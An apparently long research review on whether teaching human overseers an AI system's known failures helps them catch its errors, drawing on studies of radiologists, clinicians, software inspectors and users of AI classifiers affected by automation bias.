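A well-known experiment suggests that experts can miss a lot when they look for one thing. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes how Harvard researchers asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer, in five CT scans. The scans averaged about ten nodules each. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 (83%) did not report it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them looked straight at it.

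The nodules were bright and the gorilla was dark, so radiologists searching for nodules apparently missed a large object that looked different. The experiment is good evidence that people can overlook something obvious while looking for something else.

However, the gorilla study does not show that training on a list causes such errors, because all the radiologists had the same task and no group looked at the scans without searching for nodules. There was also no AI system whose advice could have misled them. A gorilla is an odd test of clinical attention because it can't be a medical finding. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists train to detect incidental findings, problems other than the one they are looking for, and may have particular ways of searching for them. They might therefore do better with a real unexpected disease than with a gorilla. The review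 *Inattentional blindness in medicine* identifies five papers on this type of error in radiology, some of which used clinically relevant findings such as a large breast mass.

The same review also describes how radiologists who notice one abnormality in an image can become less likely to notice others, which is closer to the concern about catalogues. If this also happens with text, a clinician who quickly spots a listed error in a note may be more likely to miss a second error in it. A study with at most one error per output, like the baggage experiments, would not detect this.

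### Software reviewers with assigned faults

The strongest evidence against the narrowing of attention comes from software inspection. Reviewers read a requirements document, which describes what a planned program should do, and look for faults such as missing functions or inconsistent data.

In 1995, Porter, Votta and Basili published an experiment in which 48 graduate students inspected requirements for a water-level monitor and for a car's cruise control. Some searched however they liked, with only a general classification of faults. Others also had a checklist of questions. The rest had a "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of faults. The students worked in teams of three, and each member of a scenario team looked for a different class.

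*Are the perspectives really different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) summarises the results. Students who used a scenario found significantly more of the faults it was designed to uncover than students who used the other two methods. The three methods did about equally well on all other faults. Scenarios therefore helped students find known targets with no sign of a loss on the rest, although a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

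The lack of a loss is surprising because the scenario reviewers had good reason to ignore other faults, which were their teammates' responsibility. Perhaps following the procedure made them read the document closely enough to notice other problems too. A catalogue might have the same effect if its entries were instructions to compare a draft with its source, but probably not if they were only suspicious phrases to look for.

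The checklist was no better than having no checklist. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. Teams with scenarios found 38% of the faults, compared with 21% for the other teams. (The student figures were 51% and 35%.) Professional teams with a checklist found about 16%, while those with neither aid found about 26%. Porter and Votta report this difference as statistically significant, but it rests on four inspections for each method, and they do not give separate rates for faults on and off the checklist. The result still suggests that a list can make people worse at the whole task.

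Porter and Votta blame the checklist for asking general questions, such as whether all interfaces are clearly defined, without giving concrete ways to answer them. A catalogue that names failures but gives no method for finding them could have the same weakness. The scenarios in these experiments, however, addressed fewer than half of the faults.

Other researchers repeated the comparison with the same two documents and got conflicting results. In the table, "same" means the difference was not statistically significant.

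| Study | Reviewers | All faults found with scenarios | Assigned faults | Other faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1995 | 48 students | More | More | Same |
| Bari, 1997 | 30 students | Same | Same | Same |
| Strathclyde, 1998 | 50 students | More in one document, same in the other | No separate result | No separate result |
| Linköping, 1998 | 24 students | Same | No separate result | No separate result |
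| Lucent, 1998 | 18 professionals | More | No separate result | No separate result |

The main disagreement is whether scenarios help at all. Neither of the two studies that reported separate results found that people got worse at finding other faults. But the Bari result is less reassuring than the Maryland one, because training that does not change how people search can't narrow their attention either.

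Regnell and colleagues report two possible explanations for the disagreement, both from a later analysis that combined the five studies: the American reviewers knew the documents' notation better, and cruise control was more common in American cars. The second explanation fits badly with the Strathclyde experiment, where reviewers improved only on the cruise control document. Regnell and colleagues say that neither explanation can be tested with the existing data.

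They also ran their own experiment on a related method, in which reviewers read a document from the perspective of a user, a designer or a tester. Thirty students took part, ten for each perspective, and the three groups found much the same faults. If the perspectives had narrowed the students' attention, each group should have found more of the faults relevant to its own perspective. The result is mildly reassuring on that point, but it also suggests that the perspectives did little to direct the students' search.

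It is also unclear whether scenarios work because of their step-by-step procedures. *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection* (Lanubile and Calefato, 2004) compared scenarios with checklists that focused on the same perspective. The study, of 43 graduate students, found no evidence that the steps made reviewers more effective, and the students preferred the checklists. In the experiments where scenarios did help, the narrower focus may have mattered more than the steps.

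### A reminder compared with a list

Research on code review raises the question of whether people need a list at all. In an experiment described in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), many developers missed a common and easily detectable security flaw. A good number of them found it when the researchers told them that the code contained a flaw, so they already knew enough to recognise the problem but had not been looking for it.

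*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 150 participants, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Asking code reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find the flaws. Also giving them a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to the code and its flaws.

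This is close to a comparison between a general warning and a failure catalogue, tested on failures the catalogue lists, and the warning accounted for nearly all of the benefit. But the warning named a type of problem, so it was more specific than telling people that a system can err, and experienced developers may know common security flaws well enough not to need a list. Overseers of a new AI system won't know its peculiar failures that well, so a list could still teach them something.

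A reminder could also narrow attention. Reviewers who concentrate on security may find fewer ordinary bugs, and researchers who count only security flaws would not notice the drop.

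## Radiologists and other clinicians working with AI that errs

Like baggage screeners, radiologists search images, but many now work with software that has already searched the image and marked what it found. They need to know when to disbelieve the software as well as what disease looks like. Many experiments show that wrong advice from an AI misleads clinicians. Far fewer have tested whether training protects them, and most of those taught people about AI in general rather than about the failures of one product.

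### Cancers that the software does not mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme interpret the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The product marks suspicious regions and scores them from 0 to 100. The researchers picked cases on which the AI often failed. It missed the cancer in 14 of them and marked something harmless in another 14.

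| Median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of the 14 that the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Normal mammograms cleared, of the 14 that the AI wrongly marked | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second on the cancers that the AI missed | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Length of a fixation on the wrongly marked mammograms | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

The first row gives sensitivity as radiologists define it. The median reader found about 10 of the 14 cancers without the AI but only five or six with it. These misses are omission errors, and the readers who made them had a median of 14 years' experience.

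An eye tracker recorded the readers' fixations, the short pauses in which the eye takes in detail. The readers made fewer fixations on cancers that the AI had missed, but their gaze did not change when the AI was right. Taib and colleagues think the readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area, according to Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026).

The readers missed about twice as many cancers but made only about 6% fewer fixations per second, so weaker searching may not be the whole explanation. An average fixation rate over a whole image does not show whether a reader looked at the cancer and dismissed it or never looked at it.

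The AI's false marks did less harm. Readers cleared more of these normal mammograms with the AI than without it, perhaps because a low score reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when they worked alone, but only two did so with the AI. On both kinds of misleading case, the readers called fewer mammograms suspicious when they had the AI. In signal detection theory, this looks like a higher criterion for calling a breast abnormal.

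The experiment probably overstates the danger in ordinary work, because the AI was wrong in nearly half of the cases and the readers were not used to working with AI.

Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong advice also leads radiologists into commission errors. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes the study, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the right rating in 19.8% of cases and the most experienced in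 45.5%.

False alarms also misled radiologists in another experiment. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked radiologists whether patients needed a CT scan after a chest X-ray. Without AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of a small set of lung cancers. When a sham AI labeled the same X-rays normal, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented its results. When it labeled healthy patients abnormal, the radiologists sent at least 80.5% of them for a scan, up from 51.4% without AI.

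This seems to conflict with the mammography experiment, where false marks did no harm. The form of the advice may explain the difference, since a verdict of "abnormal" on a whole X-ray is harder to check than a scored mark on one spot. But drawing a box around the suspicious region did not significantly reduce the false alarms. The experiment was also very small, with five radiologists in the analysis, four missed cancers and eight false alarms.

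Radiologists can still benefit from AI that errs. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI. Even with this net gain, AI-supported reading can miss some cancers that a radiologist would have found alone, and training on the AI's failures would aim to help radiologists catch those.

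Some of the problem may have little to do with AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Teaching doctors about one system's failures would not change how they take advice in general, but it could help them see which advice to check.

### Feedback on a program's mistakes

*Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* (De Boo, van Hoorn and colleagues, 2012) tested whether radiologists use detection software better after seeing its mistakes. Six readers, five of them trainees, looked for lung nodules in 140 chest X-rays, 56 of which contained one. They judged each X-ray first without the software's marks and then with them. The software found 32 of the 56 nodules and made 260 false marks, almost two per X-ray.

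The X-rays came in four sets of 35. After each set, a researcher and the reader discussed each case, covering where the nodule was, which marks were right and how the reader had responded. The readers learned from failures they had just experienced, as some of the Berlin students did, rather than from a written catalogue.

| Result | First two sets | Last two sets |
|---|---|---|
| False marks accepted (all readers together) | 10 | 6 |
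| Correct marks dismissed (all readers together) | 16 | 16 |
| Nodules found without the software | 65% | 70% |
| Nodules found with the software | 66% | 70% |
| Normal X-rays cleared without the software | 79% | 74% |
| Normal X-rays cleared with the software | 80% | 77% |

None of these changes was statistically significant, and De Boo and colleagues concluded that short-term feedback does not help readers tell correct marks from false ones.

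The six readers saw 260 false marks each, or 1,560 in total, and accepted 16. Since they were already rejecting 99% of the software's false marks, they had almost no room to improve, and the experiment could hardly have found a different result for these marks.

The readers' main weakness was dismissing the software's correct marks. They dismissed 32 of the 192 they saw, and feedback did not change this. Of those 32, 25 were on nodules that were hard to see. A reader who learns that the software is sometimes right about faint shadows still doesn't know which ones are nodules.

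The design could also have hidden a benefit, because readers had already received feedback on the first set when they read the second, so the "before" half of the comparison included some training. There was no group without feedback, so the small rise in nodules found could have come from practice alone. De Boo and colleagues also give no separate result for the 24 nodules that the software missed, the kind of case in which the mammography readers did badly. The feedback covered both missed nodules and false marks, so the study provides evidence only about listed failures.

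Longer training may work better. De Boo and colleagues cite a study in which one day of training with detection software for CT scans of the colon helped readers find more disease, but they also raised more false alarms and took longer to read the scans. They may simply have become more suspicious. In a mammography study, readers who trained for four weeks found more cancers and also correctly cleared more healthy women, which suspicion alone can't explain. De Boo and colleagues suggest that people learn to use the software faster for distinct objects such as polyps than for faint ones that blend into the background.

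### A tutorial on one product's errors

A search found no trial that taught clinicians one product's known errors and then counted how many of those errors they caught. The closest study is *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024). Twenty radiologists from seven Dutch hospitals took a tutorial on an AI system that finds lung nodules on CT scans and estimates whether they are cancerous. The tutorial used three scans to illustrate obvious cancers, harmless spots that the AI had mistaken for nodules, and nodules it had missed. One version only explained these examples, while the other also included four questions with feedback on the answers.

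After the tutorial, the radiologists' average score on a test of what the AI could and could not do rose from 5.7 to 8.6 out of 11. The version with questions worked no better than the plain one. The radiologists then assessed seven more scans, first alone and then with the AI, and their test scores did not rise further. Seven scans are not much experience, but the result suggests that people don't quickly learn a system's limits just by using it.

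It is unknown whether this knowledge helped the radiologists catch errors. Ewals and colleagues recorded how often the radiologists changed their assessments after seeing the AI's results, but not how often they accepted its mistakes. The radiologists changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments, adding nodules in 23 of them. Some of these additions may have been errors, because the AI had marked at least one false nodule in four of the seven scans. The radiologists' advice on follow-up was correct in 94 assessments before they saw the AI's results and in 100 afterwards. All of them had taken the tutorial, so this difference reflects the value of the AI more than that of the tutorial.

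Drivers who studied the limits of cruise control also scored better on knowledge tests but did not make better decisions. Radiologists might do better, since they have more time and expertise. To test this, researchers could add a group that gets no tutorial, omit one type of nodule the AI misses from the tutorial, and count how many of the AI's errors each group catches.

### Changing attitudes to AI

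If radiologists follow wrong advice because they think too highly of AI, a more sceptical attitude might protect them. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested this as part of two experiments with 92 radiologists. Each radiologist rated both breasts in 15 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written the suggestions and made 8 of the 30 wrong.

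In one of the experiments, one group of radiologists first watched a video about the potential of medical AI, a second watched one about its pitfalls and limitations, and a third watched one about both. A fourth group saw no video. The videos featured authorities on medical imaging but covered AI in general and did not describe the errors in the test.

Across both experiments, the radiologists' ratings were correct 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The four video groups did not differ significantly. Because the 92 radiologists were split into seven groups across the two experiments, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect, but wrong suggestions clearly still misled radiologists who had watched a video about AI's pitfalls.

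In the same data, when the radiologists disagreed with the AI's suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time, partly because most of the suggestions were right. Training that made them disagree more often, without helping them choose when, could therefore have lowered their accuracy. A catalogue of the AI's known failures is at least meant to show people when to disagree.

### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

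In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested short warnings in three experiments with people who had no medical training. The participants pretended to be doctors and decided whether pictures of tissue contained more dark cells or more light ones, which supposedly showed whether a patient had a disease. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 pictures. Its advice was always wrong when the colours were split 60 to 40 in a particular direction, and right for all other pictures. The researchers then switched the AI off and gave participants 25 more pictures to see whether they had picked up its mistake.

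| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors on the affected type, AI on | Errors on the affected type, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 adults online) | AI can be biased and make errors | About 17% | About 14% |
| | No warning | About 30% | About 28% |
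| 3 (243 adults online) | Same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Same warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the students who heard that 20% of the advice was wrong did best. Their advantage over the students who heard nothing was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI phase, and their advantage over those who heard that 80% was correct was not significant. In the second experiment, a general warning had a clearer benefit. In the third, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on.

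Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning kept people from adopting the AI's bias, but the evidence for a lasting benefit is weaker than that suggests. After the AI was turned off, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never seen its advice, and the warned group did not. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups, 15% against 24%, was not significant.

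Where the warnings worked, they don't seem to have made people more suspicious of the AI in general. In the first two experiments, warned and unwarned participants made about the same number of errors on equally difficult pictures for which the AI's advice was right. This was probably because the pictures were easy to judge. Without AI, people misjudged only about 4% of the affected pictures, so warned participants only had to look for themselves. A radiologist who looks again at a faint shadow may still not know what it is. General warnings are therefore likely to help most where the overseer can easily check the output, such as when a clinician remembers what the patient said.

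Knowing roughly how often the AI failed did not keep people from making errors. In the first experiment, the students who heard nothing about the AI's accuracy gave the closest estimate of its error rate (22.3% on average, against a true rate of 16.7%) but still made the most errors. In the third, more than 80% of the people who had worked with the AI said they had noticed mistakes, and they put its error rate at about 20%. They seem to have learned that the AI made mistakes, but not which cases it got wrong.

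No group was told which pictures the AI got wrong. All the AI's errors were of one type, so a single sentence describing that type would have been a complete failure catalogue, with a coverage of 1. Adding a group that read this sentence would have been an easy way to compare a catalogue with a general warning, although only on listed failures.

Vicente and Matute also cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues that came somewhat closer. Participants learned about the AI's limitations and possible sources of error, and heard that they could contradict its advice, but they still followed the advice when it was wrong.

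### Courses on AI for doctors

A course of several hours can teach much more than a warning can. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The doctors then diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult unaltered suggestions from GPT-4o, and the other half could consult suggestions to which the researchers had added errors in three of the cases.

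The doctors given unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The suggestions were optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The adjusted difference in reasoning scores was 14 points. If this is an average over all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones, the doctors lost about 28 points per flawed case.

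As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial therefore cannot show that training does not work, only that 20 hours of general teaching left doctors quite vulnerable to wrong advice.

The trial also did not test a failure catalogue. The paper describes no teaching about GPT-4o's particular errors, and the researchers planted the errors in the cases, so a catalogue of GPT-4o's real failures might not have covered them. Planting errors lets researchers control what goes wrong, but it tests a catalogue fairly only if the planted errors resemble the ones the system makes.

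Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, tried a shorter lesson with 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Sixty-five students improved and 26 got worse. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so those it had misled did not seem to realise that it had. Here too, everyone attended the lecture, which covered AI in general.

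### Learning a system's errors from practice

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that clinicians who use an AI system can struggle to discover its failures for themselves, even when the evidence is available. They asked 105 doctors to decide whether to give a new drug to each of 60 imaginary patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered.

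The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. Yet the doctors gave it to 89% of the patients labeled "high" and only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "high" group and 51 for the others, when the correct rating was 50 for both. The labels influenced whom the doctors treated, and therefore what evidence they saw. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to notice that too.

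The Berlin students learned from failures that were distinct events. In this experiment, the doctors saw only whether each patient recovered, and had to compare many patients to work out that the labels were wrong.

Real hospitals can have the same difficulty. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, software that hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Hospitals had used it routinely without realising how poorly it performed. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, and when no alert sounds, they have no reason to think about the software. Someone therefore has to measure the system's errors across many patients to produce a useful catalogue of them.

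Working with AI may also weaken the skills clinicians need to catch its uncatalogued failures. Sánchez reports on 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who began using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In procedures without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients during the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% during the three months after. Other changes during that time could explain the drop. But if AI did cause it, the loss would matter most for uncatalogued errors, because clinicians have only their own skill to catch them.

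### Proposals to teach failures

Several authors want to teach radiologists how AI goes wrong. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, proposes nine skills for trainees, including asking what data a model was trained on, knowing that its accuracy can change from one hospital to another, and noticing when they have started to read faster. He also wants radiologists to write one line every time they overrule the AI or it overrules them. He argues that after a year these notes would show where the tool fails in their department.

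That would build a local failure catalogue with little effort, and it would probably be more relevant than one a developer could supply. But the notes would not include cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed, because there would be no disagreement to record. The mammography experiment suggests that these shared misses are an important danger. A department could add them by checking its old readings against later diagnoses.

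The American College of Radiology's *AI Powered Learning for Smarter Radiology Education* similarly suggests using AI errors to teach the people who work with AI. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* recommends that trainees learn the characteristic failures of language models that read images, including how to recognise invented findings. Paola Clauser, who wrote an editorial on the mammography experiment, wants radiologists to be more aware of automation bias. Hall reports that she also recommends regularly testing an AI system on cases from the hospital's own population, since a software update can change its performance without anyone noticing. Such tests would show when a catalogue of the system's failures is out of date.

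None of these proposals comes with a test of whether the teaching helps clinicians catch more errors. Most of the controlled trials that *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes are about using AI as a teacher. In one, 12 trainees learned to rate breast ultrasound images. Those who studied with diagnostic software scored 52 on average, those taught by an expert scored 54, and those who studied alone scored 38. Radiology departments can evidently run controlled trials of teaching, so they could run one on teaching clinicians about an AI product's known errors.

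Researchers have tested changing how AI presents its advice more often than teaching users about its failures. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, drawing a box around suspicious regions reduced the share of missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7%, although the boxes came in the last session, after the radiologists had seen the X-rays three times. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which explanations of the AI's output reduced automation bias among the least experienced radiologists from 41.7% to 20.0%.

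AI explanations don't always help. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference between radiologists who were given explanations and those who weren't. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and that the drop was still about nine points when the AI explained its predictions.

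Pesapane also proposes that radiologists form their own opinion before they open the AI's output. The readers in De Boo's and Ewals's studies had to do this, and most of their judgements did not change when they saw the software's results. The habit could protect against unlisted failures as well as listed ones, because it does not depend on knowing how the AI fails. But it may also lead radiologists to ignore good advice. De Boo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which readers first judged chest X-rays without detection software. The software then correctly marked 59 tumours that the readers had missed, and they dismissed 46 of those marks.

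## Users shown which cases an AI classifier gets wrong

The volunteers who judged tissue pictures for Vicente and Matute noticed that the AI made mistakes, but apparently not which pictures it got wrong, and nobody told them. Other researchers have told people which items an AI gets wrong, in experiments with classifiers, AI systems that sort items into categories such as "genuine review" and "fake review". A failure catalogue is easier to test with a classifier because the answers are clearly right or wrong and researchers can choose in advance which items the classifier gets wrong. However, participants in the main experiment had no lesson beforehand and instead saw a note beside each affected item.

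### Which patterns of error people can learn

*Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how well people learn an AI's pattern of errors when nobody explains it. Workers recruited online watched objects pass along a simulated assembly line while an AI called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. They could accept Marvin's judgement or press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The workers couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

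In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and then overrode Marvin on small red circles, but kept accepting its judgements of small blue ones. She began to treat all small circles alike only after about 45 objects. Bansal and colleagues call a belief like her early one over-fitted, because it covers fewer cases than the real pattern. An over-generalised belief, such as distrusting Marvin on all small objects, covers too many. Overseers could make either mistake with a catalogue entry. After seeing a few invented skin examinations, a clinician might watch only for those, or might start to doubt every note from a phone call.

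Workers earned more when Marvin's errors followed a simple pattern, such as red squares alone, than when they followed a more complex one, such as both red squares and small circles. They also learned more easily when all the errors fell inside the pattern. If Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and none of the others, more and more workers made the best choice as the game went on. If it was also wrong about 15% of the other objects, the share who did so stayed near 50%.

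That result is discouraging, because real systems nearly always make some errors outside any known pattern, though the payments may partly explain it. When 15% of Marvin's judgements outside the pattern were wrong, accepting such a judgement earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. A worker who understood the pattern perfectly might still have pressed the button to avoid losing 16 cents. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, so the results probably overstate how well people learn.

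It is unclear how well these findings apply to AI that writes or draws. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool to earn 50 cents. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as the number of failures rose, but did not differ significantly between failures on easy diagrams and failures on hard ones. Average bids cannot show whether people had learned where the tool failed, and Anthis and colleagues call for experiments on how easily people learn such patterns.

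### Describing an AI's weak spots

Telling people where an AI tends to fail would spare them from having to discover the pattern themselves. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short descriptions of how an AI performs on a particular kind of item. They wanted each description to be actionable, simple and significant. An actionable description helps the user decide whether to override the AI and what to answer instead. A simple one is easy to remember, which matters because earlier research had found that too much detail about a model made people worse at noticing its errors. A significant one describes behaviour that is common or has serious consequences, since people start to ignore constant warnings.

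A catalogue that meets these requirements will be short and will omit many rarer failures. Its usefulness will therefore depend heavily on how overseers treat unlisted cases.

Cabrera and colleagues argue that modern AI models are hard to repair precisely, which makes it difficult for developers to fix failures instead of describing them. They cite interviews with practitioners who fixed one problem and then saw the model start failing elsewhere. Known failures may therefore remain in a product for some time, and a repair can create new ones that developers have not yet catalogued.

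The experiment had 225 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each did one of three tasks: telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, sorting satellite images into ten classes, or sorting photographs of birds into ten species. For each task, a third of the participants worked without AI, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers with descriptions of the AI's weak spots. Each group had 25 people, or slightly fewer after Cabrera and colleagues excluded those who failed an attention check or scored below 10%.

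The AI's answers were scripted, so everyone who saw them on a given task met the same number of errors among 30 items.

| | Ordinary items | First weak group | Second weak group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| AI correct | 95% | 40% | 20% |
| Hotel reviews | Any | Under 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Any | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
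| Birds | Any | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |
| Description shown | No | Yes | Yes |

Seven of the AI's eight errors fell in the weak groups, so the two descriptions had a coverage of 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875. Their combined error ratio was 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3. By comparison, the mathematics problems that Stringham and colleagues identified had a coverage of 0.112 and an error ratio of 0.5. Few real catalogues will describe a system's errors as well as these two descriptions did.

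Cabrera and colleagues told participants with AI that it was 90% accurate so that it would seem good enough to be worth using. It was right on only 22 of the 30 items (73%). Both groups with AI were given the same figure, so the overstatement shouldn't have favoured either group.

### Woodpeckers, golf courses and fake reviews

The table shows the statistically significant differences in accuracy between the three conditions.

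| Task | All items | Ordinary items | First weak group | Second weak group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | AI with descriptions better than no AI | Both AI conditions better than no AI | None | None |
| Satellite images | None | Both AI conditions better than no AI | None | None |
| Birds | AI with descriptions better than no AI | Both AI conditions better than no AI | None | AI with descriptions, and no AI, both better than AI alone |

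The descriptions clearly helped people override the AI in only one of the six weak groups, the woodpeckers. The p-value for that group was 0.002, low enough that the result is unlikely to be due to chance, even after accounting for the six groups tested.

People working without AI could tell the two woodpeckers apart fairly well. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse, because they accepted its mistakes about birds they could have identified themselves. The description prevented this harm, but there is no sign that it helped people identify woodpeckers better than they would have without AI.

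In the satellite and bird tasks, the descriptions were similar to "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time". A user who read this about a bird knew which other species to consider and could look again. The wren description was of the same kind but made no significant difference. The AI was right about wrens twice as often, so there were fewer errors to correct, and with five wrens per person the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

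The satellite images were easy enough that people got about 90% of them right without AI. Those who saw only the AI's answers corrected its errors unprompted, so the descriptions could add little. Overseers probably don't need to be told about errors they would notice anyway.

People without AI judged only 56% of the reviews correctly, barely better than guessing. From the descriptions, participants could learn that the AI was weak on short or excited reviews, but not how to tell whether such a review was fake. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the descriptions probably didn't give people enough to act on.

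That explanation is incomplete, because a review could only be genuine or fake. If an AI classifies 20% of such reviews correctly, the opposite answer is correct for the other 80%. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a description appeared, and accepted it otherwise, would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right. The results suggest that few people did this. Perhaps the others took the description to mean that they should ignore the AI and rely on their own judgement, which was little better than a guess. An explicit instruction to choose the opposite answer might have worked, but a developer who knew when to give that instruction could have the program reverse the answer instead.

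Most overseers can't fix an AI's error by reversing its answer. A clinician who learns that an AI scribe often gets doses wrong still has to find the right dose, so an entry that lists where to look it up would be more useful than one that gives only the error rate.

### More reliance where no description appears

Cabrera and colleagues also report that people who saw the descriptions relied on the AI more for ordinary items than people who saw only its answers. They consider this effect more consistent than the help the descriptions gave with weak groups. They suggest that confining the AI's errors to a few predictable groups makes it seem more reliable everywhere else.

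The published tests don't establish that descriptions increased reliance on the AI, an effect close to what critics of catalogues fear. On ordinary items, the significant differences are between each AI condition and no AI. Showing that descriptions increased reliance would require a difference between people with descriptions and people with AI alone. Cabrera and colleagues state that these two groups did not differ significantly on birds, and they report no significant difference on the other two tasks.

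Judging from the published confidence intervals, accuracy on ordinary reviews was about 13.5 percentage points higher with AI alone than without AI, and about 20.5 points higher with AI and descriptions. The descriptions therefore added about 7 points, but the groups were so small that this estimate is uncertain by around 10 points in either direction. On ordinary satellite images, the descriptions added about 1 point. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, so higher accuracy there mostly means that people agreed with it more. It is plausible but unproven that the descriptions made people rely more on the AI. The two groups that used the AI also reported similar trust in it.

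If people did rely on the AI more for items outside the weak groups, they were right to do so. The AI was correct on 95% of those items, compared with 73% of all items, so the absence of a description was good evidence that its answer was correct.

Relying more on the AI helps as long as it is more accurate on the undescribed items than the person would be alone. People who got 56% of the reviews right would have gained even from an AI that got about 60% of the ordinary ones right, but people who got 90% of the satellite images right would have lost accuracy by deferring to an AI that got about 85% right. Many overseers are more like the people who judged the satellite images. A clinician who was present at a consultation and reads the draft carefully can correct most of its errors, so relying on the AI more saves time but lets more errors through.

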